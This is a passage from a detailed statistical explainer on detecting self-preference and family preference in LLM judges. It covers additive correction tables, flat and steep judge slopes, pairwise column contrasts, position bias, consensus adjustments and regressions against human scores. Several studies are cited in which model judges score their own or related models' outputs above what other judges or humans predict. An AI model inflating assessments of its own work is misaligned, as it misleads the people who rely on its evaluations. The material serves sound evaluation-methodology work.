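More than half of C's extra point is gone. The point raised the mean of C's row by a third of a point, making C look more lenient, and the mean of C's column by the same amount, making C's outputs look better. It also raised the overall mean by a ninth of a point, so 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 of it is left.

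The missing part has spread to other cells. A and B now each appear to favour themselves by 0.11, although neither does. C appears to score A and B 0.22 points too low, which could look like a bias against competitors. The error is smaller in larger tables. With ten models, double-centring keeps 81% of the extra score one judge gives itself and adds only 1% of it to each of the other self-scores.

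Family preference causes a similar problem even when the diagonal is left out. If two models from one developer each give the other half a point extra, each will look more lenient as a judge and better as a target than it is. In a ten-model table, this raises each model's predicted self-score by about 0.1 and hides that much self-preference. The remedy is to exclude the scores that models in the same family give each other from the baseline too.

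Many studies estimate one average self-preference for all judges instead of one for each. In a complete square table, this average equals the average of the raw self-other gaps, because each model appears once as a judge and once as a target, so severity and quality cancel out across the group. In the worked table, the raw gaps are +1.5, 0 and −0.5, and the corrected effects are 0, 0 and +1, so both average +0.33. Controlling for severity and quality still changes which judges seem to favour themselves.

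### Ten judges and 300 story plans

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) applied the additive method to a task in which the targets selected text rather than writing it. Ten models received the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, which described events, characters, settings or styles. Thirty times, each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story. Each of the ten models then scored all 300 selections three times, for a total of 9,000 evaluations. The researchers did not tell the judges which model had made each selection. In a second experiment, they labeled selections as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely.

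Every model chose from the same sentences, so a judge could not favour its own wording. The models' choices were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The judges gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence (whether the ingredients fit into one story), "dimensionality" (whether they give one another meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point). The researchers did not check this rubric against human ratings, so "quality" here refers to what the judges agreed on.

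Averaged over the four scores, the raw self-other gaps ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and seven of the ten were positive. Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own selections significantly higher than other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen scored theirs significantly lower. The other judges also scored Kimi's and GPT-5.5's selections highly.

The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression with a separate baseline for each judge, each selecting model and each individual selection. Another coefficient, shared by all ten judges, measured how much higher judges scored their own selections. It was +0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23).

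Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished good selections from bad. On every part of the rubric, at least 81% of each judge's scores were one of two neighbouring numbers. When the researchers removed these judges, the coefficient fell to +0.003, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.06. They concluded that the apparent self-preference had come from these two judges and from differences in the quality of the selections.

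The first of those causes needs explaining, because it isn't obvious how two judges that scored their own selections about the same as everyone else's could have produced an appearance of self-preference. The ten raw gaps average +0.182, so with all ten judges included, controlling for severity and quality left the average unchanged, as it must in a complete table. The effect vanished only when the two flat judges were removed. But their raw gaps were only +0.04 for Llama and −0.08 for Mistral, and leaving them out raises the average raw gap to +0.23.

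### Why a flat judge can seem to favour itself

The additive model assumes that all judges respond equally to quality. If the panel as a whole scores one target a point above another, every judge should do so too, apart from interactions. Real judges vary, and a more realistic description gives each one a slope, *b*:

score = average + judge effect + *b* × target effect

A judge with a slope of 1 follows the panel. A flat judge has a slope near 0, and a judge that exaggerates differences has a slope above 1. The additive model predicts the judge's self-score as if *b* were 1, so even without any self-preference its prediction is off by

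(*b* − 1) × the judge's own target effect

In a small table the error is larger by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), because the judge effect has to be estimated only from the judge's scores for other targets.

Suppose a judge gives every target 5.5, and the panel rates the judge's own outputs 1.5 points below average. The additive model subtracts 1.5 from the judge's general standard and predicts a self-score of about 4. The judge seems to favour itself by about 1.5 points because it gives itself 5.5, the same score it gives every other target. A flat judge with strong outputs would seem to underrate itself. The signs reverse for judges with steep slopes, which seem to favour themselves when their outputs are strong.

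Psychologists have a similar correction for people. Kenny (2021) recommends estimating how strongly self-ratings follow the perceiver and target effects instead of assuming a weight of 1 for each. In a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 2,992 participants, he and Tessa West found average weights of 0.79 for the perceiver effect and 0.64 for the target effect. So if others rate someone 1.5 points below average, subtracting the full target effect makes a typical self-rating look 0.54 points too high. These weights are averages over many people, but a language model usually scores several other targets, so the evaluator can estimate its slope separately.

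The flat-judge explanation works in the story experiment only if Llama and Mistral made weak selections. We can estimate how the other eight judges scored those selections from the published averages and coefficients.

| Part of the rubric | Mean score for Llama's and Mistral's selections | Mean score for the other eight models' selections | Coefficient with ten judges | Coefficient with eight judges |
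|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 5.1 | 4.5 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Dimensionality | 2.9 | 4.6 | +0.32 | +0.04 |
| Coherence | 1.6 | 3.5 | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| Tellability | 4.3 | 5.6 | +0.28 | +0.07 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | +0.18 | +0.00 |

Both columns of scores come from the eight judges that remained, and neither includes a judge's scores for itself.

The eight judges scored Llama's and Mistral's selections about a point lower overall, so the additive model predicted that Llama and Mistral would also score their own selections about a point lower. They didn't, and the difference appears in the model as self-preference. Their self-scores were on average about 0.8 points above the additive prediction, which accounts for more than four fifths of the +0.181.

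The separate parts of the rubric provide a further check. On coherence, the other eight judges scored Llama's and Mistral's selections almost two points below the rest. Llama and Mistral scored their own selections nearly half a point below the others', which looks like modesty but is a much smaller gap than the additive model predicted. On originality, the eight judges scored the pair's selections above average. A flat judge with strong outputs cannot create false self-preference, and removing the pair made almost no difference to the originality coefficient.

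Mistral's selections may have been both original and incoherent because they were close to random. Two of its selections typically overlapped only slightly more than two random ones would. Randomness doesn't explain Llama's selections, which were much more consistent.

The paper's explanation, in an appendix, is that the regression treated the flat judges' near-zero gaps as evidence about self-preference. These gaps raised the average because the regression predicted clearly negative gaps for two models with such weak selections. Near-zero gaps alone would have pulled the average towards zero.

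Removing the two judges was therefore reasonable, and the test for removing them did not depend on how they scored themselves. But a cut-off treats the other eight as having the same slope. A judge that only just passes can still produce part of the same error, and so can a judge with a steep slope and strong selections. Estimating each judge's slope would address both cases without discarding any judges.

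### Why the average does not clear each judge

An average of +0.003 could mean that none of the eight judges favoured itself, or that some did while others underrated themselves by as much. To allow for such differences, the researchers refitted the regression to all ten judges with a *random slope*, which lets the extra score for a judge's own selections vary from judge to judge. "Slope" here does not refer to how steeply a judge's scores rise with quality.

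The average stayed at +0.181, but its confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The earlier interval was too narrow because its calculation assumed that all ten judges had the same self-preference, which thousands of ratings could measure precisely. If self-preference can vary between judges, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of judges. The estimated standard deviation between judges was 0.41, and dividing it by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.13. With that much variation, it would take about 20 judges to statistically distinguish an average of +0.18 from zero. The result is compatible with either no average self-preference or an average of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

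The variation between judges is more informative than the average. If the effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.41, about one judge in five scores its own selections more than half a point too high, and about one in twenty scores them more than half a point too low. Some of this variation is error from the two flat judges. The rest could be self-preference, steep scales, or tastes that a judge applies to every selection and that its own selections happen to satisfy. Someone who wants to use Kimi K2.6 as a judge needs an estimate for that model, which neither the average nor the standard deviation provides.

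The MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues can be used to test each judge separately. The additive prediction in the table below uses the formula for self-scores. The second prediction uses a slope estimated for each judge. Each target's quality is estimated from the other four judges' scores, adjusted for those judges' severity. A straight line fitted to the judge's scores for the four other targets against these quality estimates then predicts the judge's score for its own outputs.

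| Judge | Self-score | Additive prediction | Excess | Slope | Excess after allowing for slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8.02 | 6.33 | +1.7 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT | 8.67 | 7.87 | +0.8 | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemini | 9.88 | 9.52 | +0.4 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude | 8.52 | 8.19 | +0.3 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama | 8.71 | 8.48 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

By the additive prediction, all five judges favour themselves, and Qwen does so by far the most. Qwen is also the flattest judge and the weakest target, and once its slope is included nearly all of its excess disappears. The small positive figures for Gemini and Claude disappear for the opposite reason, since both are steep judges with strong answers. (Gemini's second prediction is about 10, the top of the scale, so it could hardly have scored itself any higher than predicted.)

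The off-diagonal scores support this reading. The largest interaction among them is in Llama's score for Qwen, which is 0.9 points above the additive prediction. That is more than GPT's excess for its own answers, and self-preference cannot be the cause because Llama and Qwen are different models from different developers. Llama's scores differ fairly little between strong and weak answers, so it scores weak answers higher than the additive model predicts.

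Only GPT still has a sizeable excess. The estimate of 0.7 matches the earlier comparison of GPT's score for itself with its scores for Gemini and Claude. It is still weak evidence, because four targets are very few for fitting a line. Even if the quality estimates are treated as exact, the 95% prediction interval for GPT's excess runs from about −0.7 to +2.1.

More targets would narrow that interval, and they don't have to be judges too. An evaluator could add answers from ten other models to the table and have the same five judges score them. Each judge's line would then be fitted to 14 targets instead of 4. Some of the new targets should be about as good as the judge's own outputs, so that the prediction doesn't depend on extending the line beyond the scores used to fit it.

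## Pairwise comparisons, where leniency cancels out

A judge's ratings reflect both its leniency and its assessment of each target. Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers removes the leniency. A lenient judge might rate two answers 8 and 7 where a strict one rates them 6 and 5, but both would pick the first. Each comparison is worth one unit of support, which goes to the winner or is split equally if the judge declares a tie.

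Suppose a judge compares every pair among four targets, splitting one point between the two targets each time. The six comparisons give six points in total, and each target appears in three of them, so the four targets' average shares add up to 6/3 = 2. Every judge therefore gives an average share of one half, regardless of how it judges the answers, so the judge effect in the additive equation for ratings is zero. The target effect remains, because a better target wins more than half of its comparisons under most judges.

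However, a pairwise comparison cannot show whether a judge overrated one answer or underrated the other. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, used ratings from three judges. Only GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first, and it did so by giving Claude Opus 5 a 6.40, while the other two judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. In a pairwise test, Sol's harshness towards Opus would appear only as extra wins for Sol.

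### Comparing within a row or within a column

*Who Judges Matters* shows how easily target quality can be mistaken for bias once severity cancels out. The study used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and 194 prompts from three chat benchmarks. A judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own text, so the study measures family preference, but the same algebra applies to self-preference.

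Write P(*j*, *c*) for the average share of support that judge *j* gives family *c*. An obvious measure of bias stays within the judge's row of the table and subtracts its average support for the other three families from its support for its own. Since the row adds up to 2, that average is (2 − P(*f*, *f*))/3, and the measure reduces to

row contrast = 4/3 × [P(*f*, *f*) − 1/2] = 4/3 × (quality of family *f* + interaction)

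This measure is the judge's win rate for its own family on a different scale. It doesn't include other judges' verdicts, so a judge from a strong model family will look biased.

The alternative stays within the family's column and compares judges:

column contrast = P(*f*, *f*) − the other three judges' average support for family *f*

Comparing a judge's verdicts on its own family with other judges' verdicts on that family removes the family's quality, which is the same whoever judges it, and leaves only the interaction between judge and family. The same comparison fails with ratings because judges differ in severity, but it works here because a judge choosing between two responses can't be severe or lenient towards both.

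| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.057 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen is strongly biased and Yi is not biased at all according to the row contrast, but the two are equal according to the column contrast. The families are listed in order of ability, as estimated by the Bradley–Terry model, which infers strength from wins and losses. The row contrast follows that order almost perfectly (a correlation of .95), while the column contrast does not (−.24). Four families are too few for the correlations to mean much by themselves, but the algebra predicts the one for the row contrast.

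Both contrasts average +0.067 over the four families (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), just as raw and corrected gaps have the same average in a complete table of ratings. A family's answers received 55.1% of the support from their own family's judge and 48.3% from the other families' judges. For scale, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular pairwise leaderboard, was 1.1 percentage points.

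Rankings work the same way, because putting eight answers in order gives 28 pairwise comparisons. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions (range 0.32 to 2.94). Each model also held one simulated consultation for each of 200 patient scenarios, and the judges ranked these after seeing the first two, four, six or all eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first at two turns and last at eight. The win rate it gave its own consultations, a row measure, fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its column contrast stayed between +0.4 and +0.6 positions.

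However, column contrasts have a ceiling, because no answer can rank above first. The published figures imply that the other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0 and that Opus gave them about 1.04. Its contrast of +0.97 was therefore almost as large as it could be. GPT-5.6 Sol's contrast was about three times as large, at +2.94, but this doesn't show that its self-preference was three times as strong. The other judges ranked Sol's answers much lower, so its contrast could be much larger.

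### How well the family effect holds up

The overall effect in *Who Judges Matters* stayed positive in several checks. It was +0.062 on 62 prompts held back for confirmation, and +0.066 when smaller judges, run at higher numerical precision, repeated part of the judging. Across 72 ways of analysing the data, it ranged from +0.039 to +0.231. Dropping the Qwen judge changed it more than any other single removal, to +0.037. Adding blind human verdicts to a regression barely changed the family coefficient (0.370 before, 0.382 after), although the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

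Flat judges can still mislead, because forcing a choice removes differences in severity but not in scale use. A judge that picked winners at random would give every family about 0.5. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other judges gave it 0.421, so a random judge in place of Yi's would have produced nearly the same column contrast. We can roughly check for flatness by counting how often each judge contradicted itself when the two answers swapped places. Yi's judge did so on 53.4% of pairs, slightly less than the average for the other three, so there is no sign that it was unusually flat.

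The evidence that all four judges favour their own family is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because in a zero-sum table one judge's bias also changes the scores in the other families' columns. Suppose only Gemma's judge is biased, and it gives Gemma an extra share *d*. Its row must still add up to 2, so each of the other three families loses *d*/3 if the loss is split evenly. One of the three outside judges in Llama's column is now *d*/3 too low, which lowers their average by *d*/9. Llama's judge then appears to favour Llama by *d*/9 even though its own verdicts haven't changed, and the same happens to Qwen and Yi.

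Gemma's contrast of 0.084 could add only about 0.009 to each of the others in this way, so no single biased judge explains the table. But the leaks add up. If each judge takes its extra support equally from its three rivals, then each column contrast equals that judge's own bias plus one ninth of the other three biases combined. Solving the four equations gives these estimates:

| Family | Column contrast | Estimated bias of its own judge |
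|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.084 | +0.069 |
| Qwen | +0.076 | +0.060 |
| Yi | +0.076 | +0.060 |
| Llama | +0.034 | +0.013 |

Over half of Llama's contrast is spillover. The contrast's published margin of error is about ±0.027, so the remaining 0.013 is indistinguishable from zero. In the higher-precision run, the same correction leaves Llama at about 0.010 and Qwen at 0.017, and only Gemma and Yi stand out. The evidence for family preference is therefore good for Gemma and Yi, fair for Qwen and poor for Llama.

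The leak is smaller in larger panels and falls to *d*/49 with eight judges. But the biases in the medical study were large enough that, together, their leaks account for about 0.17 of the 0.32 positions by which Qwen 3.8 27B seemed to favour itself. When Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking, on 100 of the questions, that judge's contrast was only 0.16, no more than the leaks would produce.

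The design of *Who Judges Matters* also allows a baseline for the Llama judge that no judge's preference for its own family can distort. When Llama's answer is compared with Yi's, the verdicts of the Qwen and Gemma judges provide this baseline, because neither answer comes from their own families.

### Position bias

Judges in pairwise comparisons can also show *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Evaluators detect it by running each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. In *Who Judges Matters*, 55.4% of pairs overall got a different winner after the swap. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen's judge, 47.3% for Llama's, 53.4% for Yi's and 78.8% for Gemma's.

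Random error alone cannot produce rates that high. Suppose a judge has a settled preference for one of two answers and picks it with probability *p* each time, regardless of order. Its two verdicts conflict when it picks that answer exactly once, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is at most one half, the value for a judge that tosses a coin. If the judge instead ignores content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, its verdicts conflict when it picks the same position twice, which has a probability of *q*² + (1 − *q*)², or at least one half. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88.

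A rate below 50%, like Llama's or Qwen's, could come from random error or from a milder position bias that only sometimes overrides the judge's view of the content. The direction of the conflicts is more informative, since random error should favour both positions equally. Across the whole panel, the first answer won 77.8% of the time. Consistent pairs always split evenly between the two positions, so this is about the figure we would expect if every conflict had gone to the first answer. Nearly all the conflicts therefore went to the first answer, including Llama's and Qwen's.

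Repeating a comparison without swapping the answers separates noise from position effects more directly. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) did this with judges of edited images. Swapping the images reversed up to 60.9% of decisions, while repeating the comparison in the same order reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%.

The size and direction of the habit vary by judge. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for comparisons of news summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini leaned the same way less strongly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly leaned. As data came in, the estimates for the three judges settled at clearly different levels, which suggests that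 the habit is a stable trait of each judge on that task.

Recent comparisons still find that judges give inconsistent verdicts when the two answers swap positions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges did so in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a rate of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B. The 50% limit on such rates doesn't apply where judges may declare ties, because a judge choosing at random between A, B and a tie would be inconsistent two thirds of the time.

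Position bias can look like self-preference if the judge's own answer tends to appear in the favoured position. Randomising the order prevents this on average, and judging each pair in both orders prevents it for every pair. *Who Judges Matters* averaged the two verdicts, so a pair with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

But averaging over the two orders can also hide real preference. Suppose a judge adds three points to whichever answer comes first and one point to its own. If the two answers are equally good, the judge's own wins 4 to 0 when it comes first and loses 1 to 3 when it comes second, so the average is a tie and the extra point has no effect. If its own answer is better by 2.5 points, it wins in both orders, but without the extra point it would lose when it came second. The preference shows only on pairs where the extra point changes a result.

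This matters most for Gemma, whose judge gave conflicting verdicts, which count as ties, on nearly four fifths of its pairs. On the pairs where judges were consistent, the paper found an overall effect of +0.211, three times the headline figure. This isn't a corrected estimate, because consistent pairs are those where the judge favored one option strongly enough to overcome the effect of position, for whatever reason, and many more of them came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's. The true size of the preference remains uncertain, though averaging has probably made it look smaller.

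### Who sits on the panel

In *Who Judges Matters*, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when a panel balanced across the four families was replaced with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Family preference probably caused only part of that, because any change of judges will alter some close results. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using Gemma's judge alone changed 58.3%, but that judge tied most of its pairs because of position bias.

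The simplest precaution is to exclude a model and its relatives from the panel that judges it. With ratings, this means some targets face stricter panels than others, as *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional companionship, points out. *CompanionBench* instead estimates each judge's severity and keeps all the scores, including those from judges made by the target's own vendor, which were 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than expected. This corrects for severity but only dilutes the vendor preference. With pairwise comparisons, excluding judges doesn't make some panels stricter than others, because all judges have the same average score.

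Excluding related judges doesn't always change the result. Four models in *AlienBench* (2026), which measures structural novelty in model outputs, came from the same provider as one of the judges, and none of them fell in rank when that judge was removed. The paper notes that this test would miss a preference too small to change a rank. Panels with few neutral judges are more exposed to self-preference. Two of the three judges in *K-Bench* were also contestants, and the paper recommends excluding contestants or adding enough neutral judges to outnumber them.

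### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Another approach keeps the biased judges and adjusts their verdicts. Zhang and Wang's method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, describe, starts from Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Each judge keeps a rating *R* for every target. When targets *i* and *j* meet, the judge's rating for *i* changes by

*K* × (result − expected result)

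The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. *K* sets how much one comparison can change those ratings. Ordinary Elo uses the same *K* for every comparison, here 32.

UDA trains a small neural network to choose a new *K* for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a fraction. The network's inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question, so the network can learn to discount the judge's vote for an answer that closely resembles the judge's own. Training uses no human labels. It rewards the network for bringing each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

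Ten models served as both judges and targets. On a new set of 100 prompts, their ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges before the adjustment, and from 15% below to 4% above after it. The narrower range is weak evidence about self-preference, because the network's training rewarded this kind of agreement between judges and would have shrunk a justified difference too. Human judgments are a better test, and the judges' average correlation with them rose from .65 to .81.

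Averaging the ten judges' unadjusted ratings did even better, with a correlation of .89. The adjustment is therefore most useful to someone who can run only one judge once the network has been trained.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer and retrained the network. The judges then agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human judgments fell to .51, below its starting value.

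The objection to any correction of this kind is that it penalises a judge that correctly disagrees with the others. Zhang and colleagues accept that well-calibrated judges may lose some accuracy, and that a bias shared by most judges would pass into the consensus. How serious these problems are depends on how often judges make the same mistakes.

They do so often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. The average correlation between two judges' errors was .39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

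effective judges = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, where independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of those sentences are ambiguous even to people, so "wrong" is debatable. But the result was similar for pairs of answers with a known winner. The nine judges were worth about 2.0 independent ones, and their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, against 95.5% for the best single judge. (Finding out which judge is best requires the answer key.)

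More capable judges are no more independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known winners. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight judges raised that number to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate than the original three.

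Choosing judges from different developers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But in Kohli's main test the difference was small, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as the Gemini models did with one another.

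Correlated errors weaken both the column contrast and consensus methods like UDA. Suppose a judge's own answer is the only correct one and the other judges share a misconception. The judge ranks its answer first and the others rank it near the bottom, which is the same pattern the table would show if the judge had favoured a bad answer of its own. The column contrast therefore shows strong self-preference, and a consensus correction would push the judge towards the others' mistake.

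## Checking the judge against an outside measure of quality

Comparing judges with one another can't correct a mistake they all make. To correct it, an evaluator needs a reference score, usually from human raters.

A reference score also simplifies the analysis by letting an evaluator study one judge at a time. Without it, the evaluator has to estimate every target's quality and every judge's severity from the same few scores in a square table of ratings. When quality is measured separately, the evaluator can use a judge's scores on outputs it didn't write to estimate the judge's severity and how steeply its scores rise with quality. It doesn't matter if the human raters are consistently stricter or more lenient than the judge, because any constant difference between them counts as the judge's severity.

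### The regression, term by term

Spiliopoulou and colleagues put this into a regression, which predicts every score a judge gives:

score = base + judge effect + *b* × reference score + self-preference + family preference + dimension effect

- The base is a starting level shared by all judges.
- The judge effect is one judge's departure from that level.
- The slope, *b*, is how much the judge's score rises when the reference score rises by one. Each judge has its own.
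- Self-preference is a constant that applies only when the judge wrote the output.
- Family preference applies only when another model from the judge's family wrote it. The judge's own outputs are left to the self-preference term, so that no bonus counts twice.
- The dimension effect allows for differences between, say, conciseness and helpfulness. It is the same for all judges.

The judge's own outputs have a separate term, so they can't raise or lower its estimated severity. Each judge also has its own slope, which accounts for judges whose scores change little with quality. In the additive tables, this flat scoring made weak models seem to favour themselves.

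Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate the regression with a judge whose slope is 0.8 and whose self-preference is 0.25, leaving out the other terms. The judge scores an output of quality 0.5 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if another model wrote it, and at 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 if the judge wrote it. The table below keeps the quality of the other models' outputs at 0.5 and changes only the quality of the judge's own.

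| Quality of own outputs | Score for own outputs | Score for others' outputs | Raw self-other gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.40 | +0.49 |

Self-preference is 0.25 in every row, but the raw gap matches it only when the outputs are equally good.

### Results for nine models from 2024

Spiliopoulou and colleagues took 596 prompts from public collections of questions and summarisation tasks, and had nine models respond to each one. The same nine models then scored all 5,364 responses for completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, faithfulness to the source, correctness and soundness of reasoning. Three trained people also scored each response, and the mean of their scores served as the reference. The responses and judgments date from November 2024, so the values are out of date, but the method is still current.

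GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human scores predicted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than predicted. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both seemed to favour themselves in the raw averages, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo still did after the adjustment for human scores. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

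The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The regression found self-preference of about 0.02, which would be enough to decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first if their scores were that close.

A single figure per judge also hides how much self-preference varies by quality dimension and task. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on correctness, and Mistral Large on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B judged the faithfulness of its own responses especially harshly, although the human raters saw hardly any difference between models on that dimension. Most judges favoured themselves more on open questions than on summaries, but the type of task may not be the reason. The summarisation datasets were older, and the judges may have learned what a good summary looks like from training on them.

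The statistical test was fairly permissive. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 90% confidence intervals, so with nine judges we'd expect about one false alarm even if none had self-preference. Their standard errors allow for uneven noise, but apparently not for correlation between the six scores a judge gives one response. If those scores are positively correlated, as they were in the audit of Brazilian essays, the intervals are too narrow.

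The main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines, and when they used a regression designed for ordered categories instead of points. Adjusting for response length also hardly changed the estimates of self-preference. Judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this link nearly vanished once the regression included the human scores. In a separate dataset with ratings from crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 also favoured themselves.

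Another check used the average scores of one family's judges as the reference instead of the human scores, after removing that family's own judgments and responses from the data. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and Llama 3 8B still marked itself down.

### Errors in the human scores

The regression treats the human scores as the true quality of each response, but the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, averaged only 0.28. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, and about 0.15 for conciseness, faithfulness and soundness of reasoning.

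Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, and that alpha is known to be unreliable when most scores are the same. This is a fair defence of the raters, but it doesn't help the regression. If nearly every response deserves the top mark, raters can agree most of the time and still fail to identify the few that are worse.

The raters also had an average "accuracy" of 91% on responses that a team of experts had scored. A score counted as accurate if it fell between the lowest and highest of three expert scores. The rank correlation between the raters' average scores and the experts' was only 0.33, and it was 0.12 for conciseness.

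Random errors in the human scores don't simply average out. They weaken the link between the human scores and the judge's scores, so the regression underestimates the judge's slope and removes too little of the difference in quality between its own outputs and other models'. The part it misses goes into the self-preference term. If *reliability* is the share of the variation in the reference scores that reflects true quality, then

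false self-preference = (1 − reliability) × *b* × (quality of own outputs − quality of others' outputs)

Strong models will therefore seem to favour themselves, and weak models will seem to underrate themselves.

We can estimate roughly how much this matters. If 0.28 is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of three raters a reliability of (3 × 0.28) / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54. With a slope of 0.8, about 37% of any difference in quality would be mistaken for self-preference. A model whose responses were truly 0.05 better than the others' would show a false self-preference of almost 0.02, about as large as the effects in the study.

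Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both strong models, had positive estimates, while Llama 3 8B, a weak one, had a negative estimate. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the estimates became slightly smaller when they removed the weakest models' responses. They suggest that bias was less visible because the remaining responses varied less in quality, but the formula predicts the same change for the strong models, since the remaining competitors were closer to them in quality.

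Errors in the human scores probably inflated the self-preference estimates for the strongest models, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive self-preference estimate despite being much weaker than GPT-4o, and Llama 3 8B rated itself most harshly where the human raters saw almost no difference in quality. The estimates were also similar when other models supplied the reference scores.

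Increasing the number of raters to twelve per response would raise the reliability to about 0.82 and cut the leftover share of the quality difference by more than half.

Adding more raters would not help if people and judges have different preferences. The regression assumes that they share any general preferences, such as one for longer responses. If only the judge prefers long responses, it will seem to favour itself when its own responses are long, and real self-preference may go unnoticed when they are short. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their length check covers the most obvious case, but not preferences about tone or structure.

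### Gold judges and the DBG score

Human ratings are expensive, so Chen and colleagues instead combined the verdicts of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, into what they called *gold judgments*. They tested judges from other model families. Their *DBG score* (difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the score a judge gives its own output minus the score that output receives in the gold judgments.

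Whether a lenient judge gets a positive DBG score depends on the kind of score. Suppose the gold judges would give a judge's own answer 7 and a rival's answer 6. In the table below, a judge that scores its own answer *g* points above the rival's has a 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) chance of picking its own, as in the Bradley–Terry model that Chen and colleagues use.

| Judge | Score for own answer | Score for rival's answer | DBG from ratings | Chance of picking own answer | DBG from pairwise choices |
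|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold judges | 7 | 6 | | 73% | |
| Lenient, no self-preference | 8 | 7 | +1 | 73% | 0 |
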